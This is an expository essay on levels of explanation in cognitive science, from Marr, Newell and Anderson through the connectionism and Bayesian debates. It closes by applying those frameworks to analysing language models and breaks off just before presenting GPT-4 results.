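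Arbib would have looked for the schemas that connect reading a number to dialling it, and for whatever keeps the digits active in between. The daughter's question might activate other schemas that inhibit them. He would also have wanted to know where in the brain this happens. Around 1970 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient with brain damage who could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits but had normal longer-term memory. This suggests that the brain holds a number for a minute differently from how it holds one for a year, so Arbib's diagram would need separate schemas for the two. Anderson could accept that and keep his single formula, since two mechanisms may together produce the behaviour it describes.

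### Whether the levels are really there

The philosopher Daniel Dennett arrived at an idea very similar to the knowledge level by asking how people predict one another. An observer who takes his intentional stance treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. An observer can also take a design stance, predicting that an alarm clock will ring at the set time because someone designed it to, or a physical stance, calculating what the clock's parts will do. Newell thought that he and Dennett were trying to describe "exactly the same class of systems" and gave rationality the same role. But Newell held that the levels exist in the system itself, whereas Dennett treated them as stances an observer takes toward it.

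Newell's argument that only special circuits can be described in terms of logic distinguishes a level from an ordinary abstraction such as mass, which applies to every object. In a message in the electronic newsletter AIList Digest (1988), Newell wrote that he saw no more reason to speak of an observer taking the intentional stance than of an engineer taking "the electronic-circuits stance".

Dennett and Newell would treat a thermostat differently. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat believes, in a minimal way, that the room is too cold. Newell's hypothesis puts knowledge directly above a level of symbols, and a strip of metal that bends with the temperature has no symbols, so it has no knowledge level. The two would make the same predictions about Ana or a chess program.

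Newell's position is hard to defend given his own commitments. If two different ascriptions of knowledge work equally well, his definition of knowledge gives no grounds for calling either one wrong. He also held that engineers can routinely build systems from a description at a genuine level. The knowledge level had not yet met that test in 1980, when nobody could write down goals and knowledge and routinely get an agent that acted on them. Newell admitted that doing so was "still mostly hope".

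Dennett held that observers could not ascribe whatever beliefs and desires they liked, because the intentional stance works by picking out real patterns in what people do, which somebody who tracked only the physics would miss. Newell conceded in the same 1988 message that the choice of description "is always pragmatic", since it depends on what one knows and wants to find out. An engineer's choice to discuss circuits is also pragmatic, but the circuits exist regardless. Dennett and Newell still disagreed about how much more than a useful pattern a level has to be, and neither proposed an experiment to settle it.

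### Competence, and the next digit

Both Marr and Newell compared their top levels to the linguist Noam Chomsky's idea of competence. In 1965 Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know of their language, from performance, what they do with it when they are tired, distracted or short of memory. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped" obeys the rules of English, but most listeners lose track of who did what. Chomsky would say that the sentence is within their competence and that the failure is one of performance.

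Marr identified competence with his computational theory. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, notes that Marr could find only two theories at that level, Chomsky's account of language and James Gibson's account of perception. Newell called knowledge "competence-like" and quoted Chomsky's admission that he had invented the term "competence" to avoid the difficulties of the word "knowledge". Marr's and Newell's top levels are easy to confuse because both draw on Chomsky's idea of competence, but Newell wanted his level to predict behavior. A grammar cannot predict what someone will say next because it contains no goals.

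Chomsky set memory limits aside as irrelevant to competence, and Newell left them to the symbol level. Anderson, however, tried to show that much of what looks like a limit is part of the best policy, so his rational analysis includes forgetting in its top-level account.

The scheme most similar to the knowledge level is in Zenon Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984), which proposes a physical or biological level, a symbolic level and a semantic level. In one of Pylyshyn's examples, a pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows that the pedestrian wants help can predict the next digit. According to McClamrock's *Marr's Three Levels* (1991), Pylyshyn's semantic explanations refer to things such as numbers or a need for assistance, which are not intrinsic parts of the state inside the head. Newell wrote in his 1988 message that his top two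 levels undoubtedly correspond to Pylyshyn's and Dennett's, although the three might interpret them differently.

Pylyshyn also separated a person's procedures from the fixed basic operations those procedures use, which he called the functional architecture. His test was whether beliefs and goals can change how something works. Ana can decide to repeat the number under her breath, so repeating it is a procedure. If no belief or incentive changes how long an unrepeated digit stays in memory, the architecture sets that duration. LibreTexts' *Levelling the Field* makes the architecture a fourth level, between algorithm and implementation.

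### What the common equation gets wrong

People who equate rational analysis with Marr's computational level can cite Anderson. He began reading *Vision* just after sending his 1983 book on the ACT* architecture to the publisher, and read Marr's advice on how to develop a theory "over and over again". According to *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, he saw how to extend that advice beyond vision when he noticed its unstated assumption. To learn about vision by studying a problem, one has to assume that vision solves the problem, that the problem has largely one best solution, and that something forced vision to adopt it. Depth perception seems to fit, since there is usually one best interpretation of the two eyes' images. Anderson came to see Marr's advice as depending on adaptation, so he could apply it wherever a problem has a best solution and people might have adapted to it.

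Anderson found Marr's term "computational theory" confusing and read the level as a statement of the computation's goals, whereas Marr meant it to specify a precise function as well as a goal. According to Bechtel and Shagrir, Marr's theories describe the function that a system actually computes, if in idealised form. The Bayesian models that grew out of rational analysis describe the function that a system should compute, and their builders assume that the mind approximates it. When people's behaviour departs from the theory, a follower of Marr therefore has evidence that the theory describes the wrong function, but a Bayesian modeller may keep the function and attribute the departure to the approximation.

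Newell did not draw on Marr in a comparable way, and his address does not cite Marr's work. He traced the knowledge level to the practice of AI researchers and to Simon's work on adaptation. Their levels also differ. Marr put what a cash register computes and the method it uses at separate levels, but Newell would treat both as facts about a program. As Shagrir and Bechtel point out, Newell and Pylyshyn merged Marr's top two levels and then added another above them. At the knowledge level, one would say that the cashier knows the prices and wants to charge the customer correctly.

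Varma groups Newell's and Anderson's top levels into a single "rational" style of explanation, along with physical laws such as Fermat's principle. The comparison with Fermat's principle suits Anderson better than Newell, because Newell's own principle does not involve optimizing anything.

Dennett made a related mistake when he equated Marr's computational level with his own intentional level and called Marr's label misleading. Shagrir and Bechtel reply that the label would be misleading only if the level merely named a task, such as detecting edges. Neuroscientists had found cells that respond to lines and edges well before Marr's theories. Marr added a mathematical function and a reason, drawn from the physical world, why that function finds edges.

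### Whether there are exactly three

McClamrock objected that both Marr's and Pylyshyn's ways of counting levels conflate two kinds of change. In a change of grain, a theorist breaks an operation into smaller operations. In a change of context, the theorist describes the same part by its role in something larger. For example, the same kind of valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them, and a theorist can tell which it is without taking it apart. A theorist can change the grain many times. A game may run on an interpreter, which is itself a program running on a machine, and each has its own algorithm. The number of such layers in a brain is an empirical question, so McClamrock saw no reason for a theory of the mind to assume there are three.

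*Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, similarly objects that brains contain systems made of areas, which contain networks made of neurons, and that one can investigate what each of these does and how it does it. Arbib's schemas fit this nesting more easily than Marr's levels do, because schemas can be combined into a new schema.

McClamrock proposed that a researcher can study three things at every layer: the procedure itself, the role its parts play in the whole, and how something else carries out its basic steps. Bechtel and Shagrir defend Marr in much the same way, arguing that his levels are levels of analysis, not of organisation. This seems right, and it explains why nobody can match the schemes one for one. Newell's hierarchy lists levels that a computer has, while Marr's lists kinds of explanation that a researcher needs. In 1988 Andrew Basden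 asked Newell whether Dennett's three levels or Newell's five were correct. Newell answered that Dennett and Pylyshyn simply had no interest in the details of the lower levels.

Eleven papers published to mark thirty years since *Vision* tested Marr's scheme. Peebles and Cooper report that John Bickle would drop both upper levels because he thinks molecular biology and neuroscience can now explain cognitive functions directly. Love argues for research that bridges all three levels, and thinks its success casts doubt on the need for Marr's distinctions. A vision scientist, also named Anderson, criticised many Bayesian models for failing to separate tasks that natural selection shaped from by-products. That objection applies to Ana, because telephone dialling is too recent for natural selection to have shaped it. John Anderson can answer that adaptation may come from learning, but he then has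 to show that people have had enough practice to learn the best policy.

Pillow (2024), whose own work starts more from data than from theory, suspects that Marr's levels are popular because they help people promote the computational approach. He observes that talks that open with the three levels nearly always go on to present that approach as the best, and that hardly anyone mentions Marr in talks on anatomy. This is a fair warning about how people use the scheme, but it doesn't show that any of the three kinds of explanation is unnecessary.

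Bechtel and Shagrir defend Marr's middle level, the algorithmic one, with an example from cell biology. In many gene networks, two components suppress each other. Researchers modelled this arrangement and found that it makes a switch, which needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input has dropped much lower. The details of the components hardly matter. The two mutually inhibiting neurons in Didday's frog behave similarly. Once the neuron for one fly has won with an input of 10, it keeps winning until the input from the other fly exceeds 20. Even with complete knowledge of their own systems, a biologist studying the genes and another studying the neurons would need a description at the algorithmic level to see that the two systems share a design.

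## How the frameworks were used in disputes between rival models of the mind

Psychologists with rival models of memory or language also appealed to levels of description in their disputes. One side would claim that the other's model described a lower level, so evidence for that model could not count against their own. They argued about levels partly because experiments rarely settled which model was better.

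### Twenty questions with nature

Newell (1972), in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, commented on papers at a symposium of experimental psychologists whose work he admired. In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, from the moon illusion to the way people search a memorised list. He also listed 24 oppositions that framed their questions, such as nature against nurture, serial against parallel processing, and one memory store against two. He compared their strategy to the game of twenty questions, in which every yes-or-no answer narrows the possibilities. But researchers never clearly settled any of the oppositions. They grew tired of them or turned to something else, and the number of open issues grew.

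Newell's example was an experiment in which people hear three items in one ear and, at the same time, three different items in the other. They find it easier to report the items one ear at a time than in pairs. In the 1950s, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch attention between the ears, and hundreds of papers followed. While Newell was preparing his comments, *Science* published a new explanation, that memories fade and the order of report changes how long each item must be remembered. Newell was confident that this would not settle the matter either.

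Newell blamed people's flexibility for the difficulty of settling disputes between rival models. The same person can do the same task by quite different methods, depending on their goals, their knowledge and small details of the experiment, so a critic can nearly always propose a method that nobody had considered. Averaging results across people makes this worse. Suppose ten people each learn a response all at once, one on the first trial, another on the second, and so on. The group's average rises by ten percentage points per trial, although nobody learned gradually.

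Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could write complete programs that perform the experimental task, instead of diagrams that leave out the difficult parts. They could study one complex task, such as chess, until they understood all of it. Or they could build a single program that performs many tasks, so that a change to fit one result would affect all the others. Newell later took the third approach with Soar. But he had already noted that a programmer could organise such a program in an immense number of ways and write almost any method in each of them.

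### Two ways to rotate a letter

Anderson proved a result that made Newell's problem look worse. In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about what form mental images take. Some, including Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn, thought people store visual information in a spatial form, somewhat like a picture. Others, including Pylyshyn and Anderson himself, thought people store it as propositions, abstract statements such as "the knight attacks the king". In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that experiments on behaviour could not decide between these views, because a theorist can make up for a difference in representation by changing the processes that operate on it.

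Anderson used an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In a picture model, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. In a propositional model, the mind holds a list of the letter's lines, with their lengths and their angles to a reference axis, and changes those angles in small steps. If the letter is tilted by 120 degrees and each step covers 10, both models take 12 steps and predict the same response time.

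The general proof takes any model that encodes a stimulus with a process *E*, transforms the result with *T* and produces a response with *D*. Suppose that *f* translates each of the model's representations into a different representation of the rival kind, and that *f*⁻¹ translates it back. The rival model can then use these processes:

*E*\* = *E*, then *f*

*T*\* = *f*⁻¹, then *T*, then *f*

*D*\* = *f*⁻¹, then *D*

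Each *f*⁻¹ undoes the *f* before it, so the rival responds to every stimulus as the original model does. To match the response times as well, the rival has to translate quickly enough to keep pace with the original. Anderson thought that a theorist could usually find a simpler *T*\* that needs no translation, as with the tilted letter.

Anderson still thought models could be tested, because a model that predicts the wrong response times is wrong, and so is every model equivalent to it. Nobody had yet produced a model that fitted all the existing results on imagery, and he thought psychologists should aim for one instead of trying to decide between pictures and propositions in general.

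Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, listed five fallacies in this argument. One was the assumption that a reversible translation always exists, which is false if one representation leaves out something the other includes. For example, "the star is to the left of the cross" does not record how far apart they are, but a picture must place them some distance apart. A person who stored only the sentence could not say later whether the gap was wide. Anderson could add the distance to the propositions, which would restore the equivalence. Experiments can therefore show what information people store, even if they cannot show its format.

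Pylyshyn preferred propositions too, but he rejected Anderson's conclusion. He restated his reply in a 1988 talk, *Rules and Representations*. In his terms, two models that give the same responses at the same times are only weakly equivalent. If one model's response times are calculated with an equation and the other's come from the number of steps it takes, he argued, any psychologist will prefer the second. Pylyshyn wanted models strongly equivalent to people, meaning that they go through the same steps. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* says he regarded "relative complexity evidence" as the main kind of evidence for this, such as whether tasks that require more steps in the model take people longer.

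This test does not distinguish between the two models of the tilted letter, since both take 12 steps. Anderson was right that gradual rotation is an extra assumption in both models. A program could subtract 120 degrees from the angle in the propositional model in one step, and it could also calculate the final position of every square in the grid at once.

Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979), and the argument about imagery continued for decades. He had allowed that physiological data could settle it but thought decisive data unlikely. Brain imaging later came close to settling it, and evidence from the brain changed the dispute more than evidence from behaviour did. Several visual areas of the brain form maps of the visual field, and most imaging studies find that these areas are active when people picture things. Damage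 to them impairs imagery. Pylyshyn (2002) replied that even if all the empirical claims were true, they would not show that mental images are depictive, meaning laid out in space like the things they show. Pearson and Kosslyn (2015), in *The heterogeneity of mental representation*, concluded instead that people can use a depictive format as well as a propositional one.

### Giving the credit to the environment

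By 1988 Anderson had a further reason to doubt that behaviour reveals mechanisms. He observed that supporters of an architecture usually pointed to a "signature phenomenon" that it explained naturally and others supposedly could not. For Soar this was the power law of practice, and for ACT\* the fan effect. For connectionist models, networks of simple units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections, it was the way people learn categories from examples. Anderson argued that we can learn a lot from all three phenomena about the world people live in, but very little about what is inside their heads.

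According to the power law of practice, each doubling of practice reduces the time a task takes by the same proportion. In the Soar account, this happens because the system learns by storing chunks. Small chunks are often useful, but there are far more possible large chunks, each rarely useful, so learning keeps slowing down. The connectionists had demonstrated category learning with a network that extracted the typical characteristics of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Anderson derived these phenomena from his rational analyses of memory and categories, and he reported that his accounts were at least as accurate as the originals.

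For this reason, Anderson treated architectures as notations, which a researcher can choose for ease of use but cannot call true or false. He called this conclusion a guess, and allowed that chunking and connectionist networks might still be how the mind achieves optimal behaviour.

Anderson's argument works well against claims that a signature phenomenon supports a particular architecture. If a programmer can set up each of several architectures to behave optimally, optimal behaviour is not evidence for any one of them. But the architectures may still differ in their errors, timing, or what is hard for them to learn, and those differences would be evidence.

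The power law was a poor signature for another reason. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and D. J. K. Mewhort examined more than 7,900 learning curves from individual learners. Exponential curves, in which the remaining room for improvement shrinks by the same proportion on every trial, fitted them better than power functions did. Averaging across learners had favoured the power law. For example, two learners might each start one second slower than their best possible time, with this excess halving every 10 trials for one and every 100 for the other. Their average excess halves after about 26 trials, again by trial 100 and again only by trial 200. Its decline slows much as a power function's does, although neither learner follows a power function. Soar's chunking and Anderson's analysis had both explained a regularity that came at least partly from averaging, a practice Newell had warned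 about in 1972.

### Mere implementation

Broadbent returned to the argument after James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a connectionist model of memory. In their model, every experience slightly changes many connections, and memories of different experiences share the same connections. In his comment, *A question of levels* (1985), Broadbent conceded that memory was probably distributed in this way. But he thought this was a fact about Marr's implementational level, whereas psychological theories belong at the computational level. On his view, psychological experiments had no bearing on the model.

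Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, pointed out that Broadbent had left out Marr's algorithmic level, where they placed their own model and most other psychological theories. Broadbent had argued that distributed and conventional storage can compute the same things. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that the same is true of different methods of sorting a list, which can differ greatly in speed. Comparing every pair of names in a list of 1,000 takes 499,500 comparisons, while a good sorting method needs about 9,000. Psychologists measure how long people take and what mistakes they make, so they need to know the method.

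Rumelhart and McClelland suspected that most people who raised the question of levels had programming languages in mind. On this analogy, a conventional theory is like a program in Pascal, a language convenient for people, and the network is like the machine-oriented code into which a compiler translates the program. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that the two match exactly only because the compiler produced one from the other. If someone writes the low-level code directly, there may be no Pascal program that corresponds to it exactly, and the brain was likewise not compiled from a psychological theory.

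They preferred an analogy with physics, which they credited to Paul Smolensky. Newton's mechanics gives nearly the same predictions as quantum theory for most everyday objects and is much easier to use, but it is an approximation, and physicists know when it fails. In the same way, they thought, familiar psychological concepts approximate what happens in a network. Their example was the logogen, John Morton's proposed unit for detecting one particular word. Experiments on how seeing a word once makes it easier to recognise again had raised the question whether each word needs one logogen or several, perhaps one for speech and another for print. A network does not need a whole number of them and could even have the equivalent of half a logogen.

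Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged that some conventional models fitted the same data as theirs, but denied that this made their model an implementation of those models. They also agreed that general views about levels would not settle the choice between the models, and that theirs would have to be judged by whether it explained memory and led to new findings. This was the right standard, but meeting it required cases in which the familiar concepts gave wrong predictions and the network gave right ones.

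Research on reading aloud provided a clearer test. In one theory, readers have two routes, one that looks up familiar words and one that applies spelling rules. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and McClelland published a network with a single route, but it read invented words such as "mave" very poorly. Derek Besner and colleagues concluded that the network implemented, if anything, only the route for familiar words, and that its failure proved the need for the other route. In 1993 David Plaut and McClelland revised the network, which then read invented words well and was still accurate on real ones. This result contradicted the prediction, based on the claim of mere implementation, that a single network could not do both.

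### John loves Mary

Smolensky developed the analogy with physics into a full account of connectionism. In a connectionist network, each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of the units connected to it and the strengths of those connections. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) placed these models between neurons and the conceptual level, at which one symbol stands for one concept. At this "subconceptual" level, a pattern of activation over many units represents a concept, and many small numerical changes achieve what a conventional program does in one step, such as fetching a fact from memory. Smolensky rejected the friendly suggestion that networks might simply show how a brain could run conventional AI programs.

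Smolensky wanted to explain why people often seem to follow strict rules, but he did not want to claim that their minds contain such rules. One of his networks answered questions about a simple electrical circuit. Its knowledge of Ohm's law was spread over many connections, but its answers obeyed the law when it had consistent information and enough time. When the information was inconsistent, it settled on the answer that fitted best. He treated the exact law as a description of the network's competence, which its performance only approximates.

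Smolensky acknowledged that it was far from clear that networks could perform high-level tasks or that they resembled real neural circuits. In a draft commentary, McCarthy (1987) asked how a network like NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, could be made "elaboration tolerant", meaning able to take in new facts without being redesigned. If a name has an unusual pronunciation, a user can add that fact to a program with explicit rules as one more sentence, but a network like NETtalk needs more training. He also noted that Smolensky's "competence" was not what linguists mean by the word and seemed to be a second way of describing performance.

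The best-known attack also came in 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that connectionist representations lack the structure of a language, in which meaningful parts combine into larger wholes. They thought mental representations must have this structure because thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This follows if both thoughts combine the same three parts, but a modeller could build a network that represents only the first thought. According to *Systematicity redux*, connectionists therefore face a dilemma. Their theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, but if they explain it by building symbols out of units, they have only implemented the theory they meant to replace.

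In 1990 Smolensky published a method that lets a network combine parts by multiplication. Suppose that activations of (1, 1) represent John and (1, −1) represent Mary. Let (1, 1) also represent the role of the one who loves, and (1, −1) the role of the one who is loved. Multiplying each of a person's two numbers by each of a role's two numbers gives four activations. Adding the results for both people gives the whole thought:

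John loves Mary: (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, 0, 2)

Mary loves John: (1, 1, −1, −1) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (2, 0, 0, −2)

No single unit stands for John, but the network can still compute who loves whom. Adding the first two activations and the last two separately gives (2, 2) in the first case, which is twice the vector for John, and (2, −2) in the second, which is twice the vector for Mary.

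Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that John is not literally a part of (2, 0, 0, 2) in the way that "John" is part of a sentence, so the method does not explain systematicity as symbols do. One can reply that a structure the network can reliably take apart is symbolic enough, but then the network is an implementation of symbols, which is the other half of the dilemma. Whether any network escapes the dilemma depends on how strictly one defines a symbol structure.

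Researchers kept proposing networks without agreeing on that definition. Six years after Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) listed several models that their designers or others had offered as answers, and found it generally unclear whether they met the challenge. In 2014, MIT Press published a volume on the same question, *The architecture of cognition: rethinking Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge*.

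In a 2023 study, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave people a small invented language in which, for example, "zup" stood for a yellow circle and "fep" meant repeating something three times. They asked people to interpret new combinations such as "zup fep", and gave the same task to a neural network trained on many other invented languages. People and the network both gave the expected answer in roughly 80% of cases. The network needed practice at combining words, so Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network's design does not guarantee systematic behaviour. But its designers did not build symbols into it, so a learner may also acquire systematic behaviour from experience.

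Even if Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that networks are implementations, that alone would not be a reason for psychologists to ignore them. McClelland pointed out that theories of problem solving, language processing and knowledge representation all came to psychology from research on implementing intelligent processes on von Neumann computers, the conventional kind that carry out stored instructions. The symbolic theories therefore also owed something to a particular kind of machine.

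### Trees, rings and networks

In August 2010 *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* printed two articles on opposite sides of a similar dispute. In one, Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and three colleagues defended Bayesian models. They argued that researchers should start with the problem the mind has to solve, find the ideal solution, then look for algorithms that approximate it and neural processes that carry out the algorithms. They thought connectionists worked in the opposite direction, starting with neuron-like mechanisms and waiting to see what emerged. They believed that starting with the problem gave modellers more freedom to compare different kinds of knowledge that people might have.

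McClelland and six colleagues replied that the structures in Bayesian models were sometimes useful abstractions but often misleading, because nothing in the actual processes of thought corresponded to them. They accepted that such models could show what would be optimal under given assumptions, but they wanted models of the mechanisms to explain how thought works and develops.

Both groups had modelled how people organise knowledge of categories. In 2008 Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum published a Bayesian model that compares possible structures for a set of objects, including trees, rings and lines, and selects the one that best explains the data without being too complicated. It arranged animals in a tree, colours in a ring and judges of the US Supreme Court along a line. Timothy Rogers and McClelland had trained a network to predict facts, such as that a canary can fly. They did not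 build a tree into the network, but it learned to separate plants from animals before it separated birds from fish, roughly as children do.

A tree is an awkward way to classify an animal like the dolphin, which belongs with mammals for some purposes and with fish for others. A network can represent both similarities by degrees, which supports McClelland's side. But explaining why the network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones requires a higher level of analysis. Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli provided such an explanation in 2019 for a simplified kind of network. They proved that the more strongly a distinction organises the training data, the faster the network learns it. The difference between plants and animals affects many properties at once, so the network learns it early. McClelland, a leading connectionist, had thus helped to produce the kind of explanation that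 Anderson recommended in 1988, one based on the structure of the environment.

The Bayesian side also changed its position. In one of the articles that Peebles and Cooper introduced in 2014, Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman proposed adding resource limits to the ideal models, as resource-rational analysis does. Other contributors still disagreed about the levels themselves. One group used models of how activity changes over time to offer an alternative to Marr's scheme, and another preferred logic to probability at the scheme's top level.

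The methods later overlapped further. In 2023 Marcel Binz, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues argued that a network trained on many learning problems from one environment comes to approximate the Bayesian solution for that environment. Botvinick had co-authored with McClelland in 2010. A researcher could now derive an ideal solution and train a network to approximate it in the same project, without either side having to concede the original point about levels.

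### When an argument about levels is fair

The disputes from 1985 onwards rely on three main kinds of argument, each of which is fair only under certain conditions.

| Argument | Used by | Fair when |
|---|---|---|
| The rival model only describes a lower level | Broadbent; Fodor and Pylyshyn | the higher-level theory already predicts everything the rival predicts, including errors and timing |
| The levels are not independent | Rumelhart and McClelland; Smolensky | some detail at the lower level changes behaviour in a way the higher-level theory misses |
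| The environment explains the result | Anderson | someone has measured the environment, and the behaviour would be the same with other mechanisms |

Whether part of a model is "mere implementation" depends on the behaviour being explained. The rules of arithmetic predict that a pocket calculator will show 4 for 2 + 2, however it stores numbers. But some calculators show 0.99999999 if a user divides 1 by 3 and multiplies the answer by 3, because they store a limited number of digits. A theorist may therefore treat the storage as mere implementation when explaining the first result, but not the second. General arguments about which level a model belonged to did not settle these disputes, because the question has to be answered for each kind of behaviour.

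A model is not at a lower level just because it is closer to the brain. Varma notes that some neuroscientists doubt how well connectionist units match real neurons, and that models built in symbolic architectures have accounted for data from neuroscience. He also argues that reducing a higher level to a lower one loses something even if the predictions are the same, because the levels help scientists understand thought in different ways. This is a good reason to keep a higher-level theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is accurate.

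Even a well-measured environment, like the one Anderson and Schooler described for memory, does not determine the mechanism. Saxe and colleagues' proof applies to a network with several layers of connections. They showed that a network with only one layer, trained on the same data, does not learn in the same stages.

### How much was settled

In 1998 the psychologist Christopher Green argued that connectionist models lacked theoretical content. Goldsmith (1998) remarked that many of Green's points had already come up in a debate that he traced back to Broadbent and others. Varma argues that theories of cognition remain disunited partly because researchers have not compared architectures at every level at which the architectures explain thought.

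Several studies have used publication records to trace how cognitive science changed. In 2015 Uriel Cohen Priva and Joseph Austerweil analysed the words used in four decades of the journal *Cognition*, which had printed Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack, and found that the journal had moved away from abstract theorising towards experiments. Loet Leydesdorff and Robert Goldstone studied the references in the journal *Cognitive Science* and found that its authors drew on a mixture of disciplines in the 1980s and 1990s but returned to cognitive psychology in the 2000s. In 2019 Rafael Núñez and colleagues concluded from citations, authors' affiliations and university courses that cognitive science had not become the unified field its founders had hoped for, and that psychology dominated it.

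These studies are consistent with researchers losing interest in arguments about architecture, but word counts and references cannot show why. Some researchers may have thought the question was settled, some may have found the arguments fruitless, and others may have continued them in neuroscience or machine learning journals.

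## How the frameworks are used in arguments about language models

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its engineers choose what to train it to do, whereas Anderson had to work out what human memory has adapted to do from newspaper headlines and his own e-mail. Language models might therefore seem the easiest case yet for predicting behaviour from purpose.

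### One system, several objectives

Engineers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model receives passages of text, mostly from the Internet, and predicts each next token. A program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Later, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also go through reinforcement learning. A program called a grader scores each attempt at a problem, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

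Each stage of training suggests a different answer to what the model is for. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that the feedback a model receives determines its task. Pre-training does not penalise a false continuation of a sentence if it is the most probable one, whereas later training penalises false answers because they are false. Two models with the same architecture but different training are therefore doing different tasks.

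Marr's scheme can handle a model trained in stages by assigning it a new function after each stage. Rational analysis has more difficulty because it derives behaviour from one set of goals in one environment, so a theorist has to decide how much weight to give each stage. Newell's knowledge level avoids the problem because it leaves out how an agent came to have its goals.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that people have repeatedly failed to predict what language models can do from the objective, the data and the architecture, even though the models look transparent at all three of Marr's levels. Engineers understand the hardware, the software is a known series of matrix multiplications, and developers specified the objective. But the matrix multiplications are the same whether a model is adding numbers or translating French, so knowing them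 does not reveal which procedure it follows for either task.

### Marr's levels as a toolkit

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose that researchers study language models with methods from psychology and neuroscience, which have long studied minds that nobody designed. They sort the methods by Marr's levels and illustrate each one, often with their own work.

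| Level | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | derive predictions from the training objective | models do better when the right answer is a common piece of text |
| Computational | compare with ideal Bayesian inference | a simple model of prediction recovers GPT-4's assumptions about how long things last |
| Computational | check against the laws of probability or logic | GPT-4's probabilities for related events do not fit together |
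| Algorithmic | look for patterns in errors | models that process images make more mistakes when objects share features |
| Algorithmic | collect judgments of similarity | models rate musical notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as people do |
| Algorithmic | ask for word associations | GPT-4 tends to link "Julia" with home and "Ben" with salary |
| Implementational | find out what activations encode | networks trained on board games represent the state of the board |
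| Implementational | change activations and observe the effect | researchers identified "induction heads", parts that help a model learn from its prompt |

In the probability test, a model might give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and, in a separate conversation, a 40% chance of no rain. The two should add up to 100%, so the excess of 10 points measures the model's incoherence. GPT-4's answers broke such rules in the same systematic way that people's do. Like people, models also judge an argument valid more readily when they agree with its conclusion.

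The study of errors goes further by supporting an inference about procedure. A system that handles many objects at once risks attaching one object's colour to another's shape, and the risk rises with the number of features the objects share. Image models readily spot a single distinctive object in a crowd, but they get worse at finding one defined by a combination of features as the crowd grows, and they sometimes report combinations that are not there. People make similar errors when they have to process a scene quickly, so Ku and colleagues infer that the models also process objects in parallel.

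Word associations are useful for studying language models because later training teaches the models to give careful answers to direct questions. When asked directly whether women are poor managers, GPT-4 cautioned against stereotypes, but its word associations still followed the stereotype. At the implementational level, researchers can replace the activations at one place in a network and observe what changes. This closely resembles Ewert's lesions in toads, except that researchers can undo the change.

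Ku and colleagues admit that the boundaries between levels are hard to draw. Neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and resource-rational analysis blurs the line between the computational and algorithmic levels. They credit Newell's 1982 paper with the idea of separating algorithms from the architecture that runs them, although its main proposal was a level above the program. Few of their results depend on which level they are assigned to. The finding about Julia and Ben would be just as informative at the computational level, as evidence about the text GPT-4 learned from. The levels are more useful when a theorist uses one to predict something, as in the first row of the table.

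### Predicting errors from the objective

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is in effect a rational analysis of language models. Anderson had characterised a system's problem by its goal, environment and computational limits. McCoy and colleagues took a language model's goal to be next-word prediction (autoregression), its environment to be Internet text, and its computational limits to be those of a neural network. They left out the later stages of training because pre-training is much longer.

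They then asked what such a system would do with a task that has nothing to do with predicting text, such as decoding a cipher. In the cipher known as rot-13, the writer replaces every letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. The model has to find the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

*P*(output | input) is proportional to *P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

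Like Anderson's formula for need odds, this combines the evidence at hand with how common the item is in general. A coded message has only one correct decoding, so for an ideal decoder the evidence factor is zero for every other sentence, and how common a sentence is makes no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero. In one test, the correct decoding was that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose the coded letters favoured "chanted" by 20 to 1 in the model's estimate, while "changed" was 1,000 times as probable in such a sentence. The product would then favour "changed" by 50 to 1.

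McCoy and colleagues made three predictions from this analysis. Models should be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text. They should do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, because they have seen more examples. The probability of the input should also matter, but less often. They set 11 tasks for five models: Claude 3, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3 and two versions of GPT, 3.5 and 4. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

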